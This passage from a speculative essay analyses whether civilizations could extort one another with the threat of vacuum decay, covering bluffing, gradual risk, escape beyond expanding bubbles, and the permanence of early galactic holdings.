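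The number of settlements also affects extortion, because a target pays only if paying makes it safer. If a billion other systems hold the same vacuum decay device, paying one owner removes almost none of the danger and encourages the others to make demands of their own. A rich civilization would do better to spend the money on inspectors. Extortion by threat of vacuum decay is therefore most likely to succeed when very few agents can make the threat.

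### Threatening with a weapon that kills its owner

Vacuum decay kills whoever triggers it, along with everyone who might have given in to the threat. In the bargaining formula, the threatener therefore loses everything it has by carrying out the threat. A threatener that enjoys its existence will almost certainly back down if the target refuses, and the target knows this.

A civilization that makes such a threat also can't earn a reputation for following through, because nobody has ever seen the threat carried out in any region where people are still alive to negotiate. Bluffers and sincere threateners therefore have identical records, and a bluffer doesn't need the device as long as others believe it exists. Selection can favor making demands backed by the threat, but never carrying it out.

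An agent that doesn't mind dying escapes this difficulty. It might own nothing, or care only about something the destruction would accomplish. The forum version of the survey mentions that someone might trigger decay to end suffering on an astronomical scale, and that a state might prepare it "as a threat to gain supremacy". An agent that wants the universe to end can threaten believably, but it may be a poor extortionist because it would still want the universe to end after its demands were met. The most dangerous threatener would be nearly indifferent to whether the universe survives, and so would be as willing to destroy everything after a refusal as to stop in return for a modest concession.

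A threatener with something to lose could risk disaster gradually, like the raiders who light cooking fires beside ripe wheat. Suppose its actions have a 1 percent chance of setting off decay each year. If the threatener owns 10 and its target 1,000, their expected losses in the first year are 0.1 and 10, so the poorer side can hold out longer. After 69 years the chance of destruction reaches one half. Vacuum decay may be hard to control this finely, because in Strumia's calculation a modest increase in beam strength turns a harmless pulse into one that destroys the universe. But as long as nobody knows where the threshold lies, each more powerful experiment carries some risk, so a threatener could still risk disaster without making it certain.

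This kind of pressure also threatens bystanders, because a bubble destroys everyone in its path. Every civilization that hears of the experiment therefore has a reason to help stop it, and the threatener would have to intimidate them all at once or hide from them all. By contrast, raiders who burn one town's fields leave other towns alone, and some of those towns may even benefit.

The remaining possibility is escape, because the universe's expansion is speeding up and a bubble that formed today would never reach galaxies now more than about 17 billion light-years away. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread at the speed of light while bubbles are set off in some of the galaxies they have already settled. The galaxies that survive are at the frontier, where no bubble can catch up. With many such events, the share that survives is roughly 12 divided by the expected number of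 events, or about 12 percent for 100 events and 1 percent for 1,000.

Real settlers would travel slightly slower than light. If each new galaxy took 100,000 years to set off its bubble, they would have to travel within about one part in 150,000 of light speed to stay ahead. Because a bubble moves almost as fast as light, an extortionist that flees beyond the reach of a bubble starting at the victim's home is also beyond the reach of any later payment from that home. It could collect one payment before fleeing, but it couldn't collect regular tribute afterward.

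Strumia speculates that intense beams of particles could press on a young bubble and hold it back or even close it. Closing it would take at least as much energy as the bubble had released, delivered in a dangerously short time, and nobody has shown that it is possible. A threatener that could do this would have a much more useful weapon, because it could limit the damage and survive.

### Whether early holdings last

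Wiblin infers from the defender's advantage that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so the division of the universe would depend on a land grab lasting a few million years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also gives reasons to expect this kind of permanence. Two of them, ageless AI institutions and an eventual slowdown in invention, resemble points Assadi makes. The third is that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their initial holders could keep them indefinitely.

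Once every galaxy has an owner that nobody can remove, aggressive civilizations can't spread by conquest, but peaceful neighbors can't displace them either. A civilization founded by extortionists might survive for billions of years without successfully extorting anyone, because it owns a galaxy. How common threats are would then depend on who won the early race for galaxies, when distances were short, defenses were new and threats were most likely to work.

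Tribute could still shift the balance afterwards, though slowly. A demand from Andromeda and our reply would take five million years, which allows about 200 exchanges in a billion years. If each exchange counts as one generation, the disposition in the earlier example, which grows 5 percent faster than its rivals, would need about 470 million years to go from 1 percent of a population to half. The universe will last that long, but the targets could use the time to scatter.
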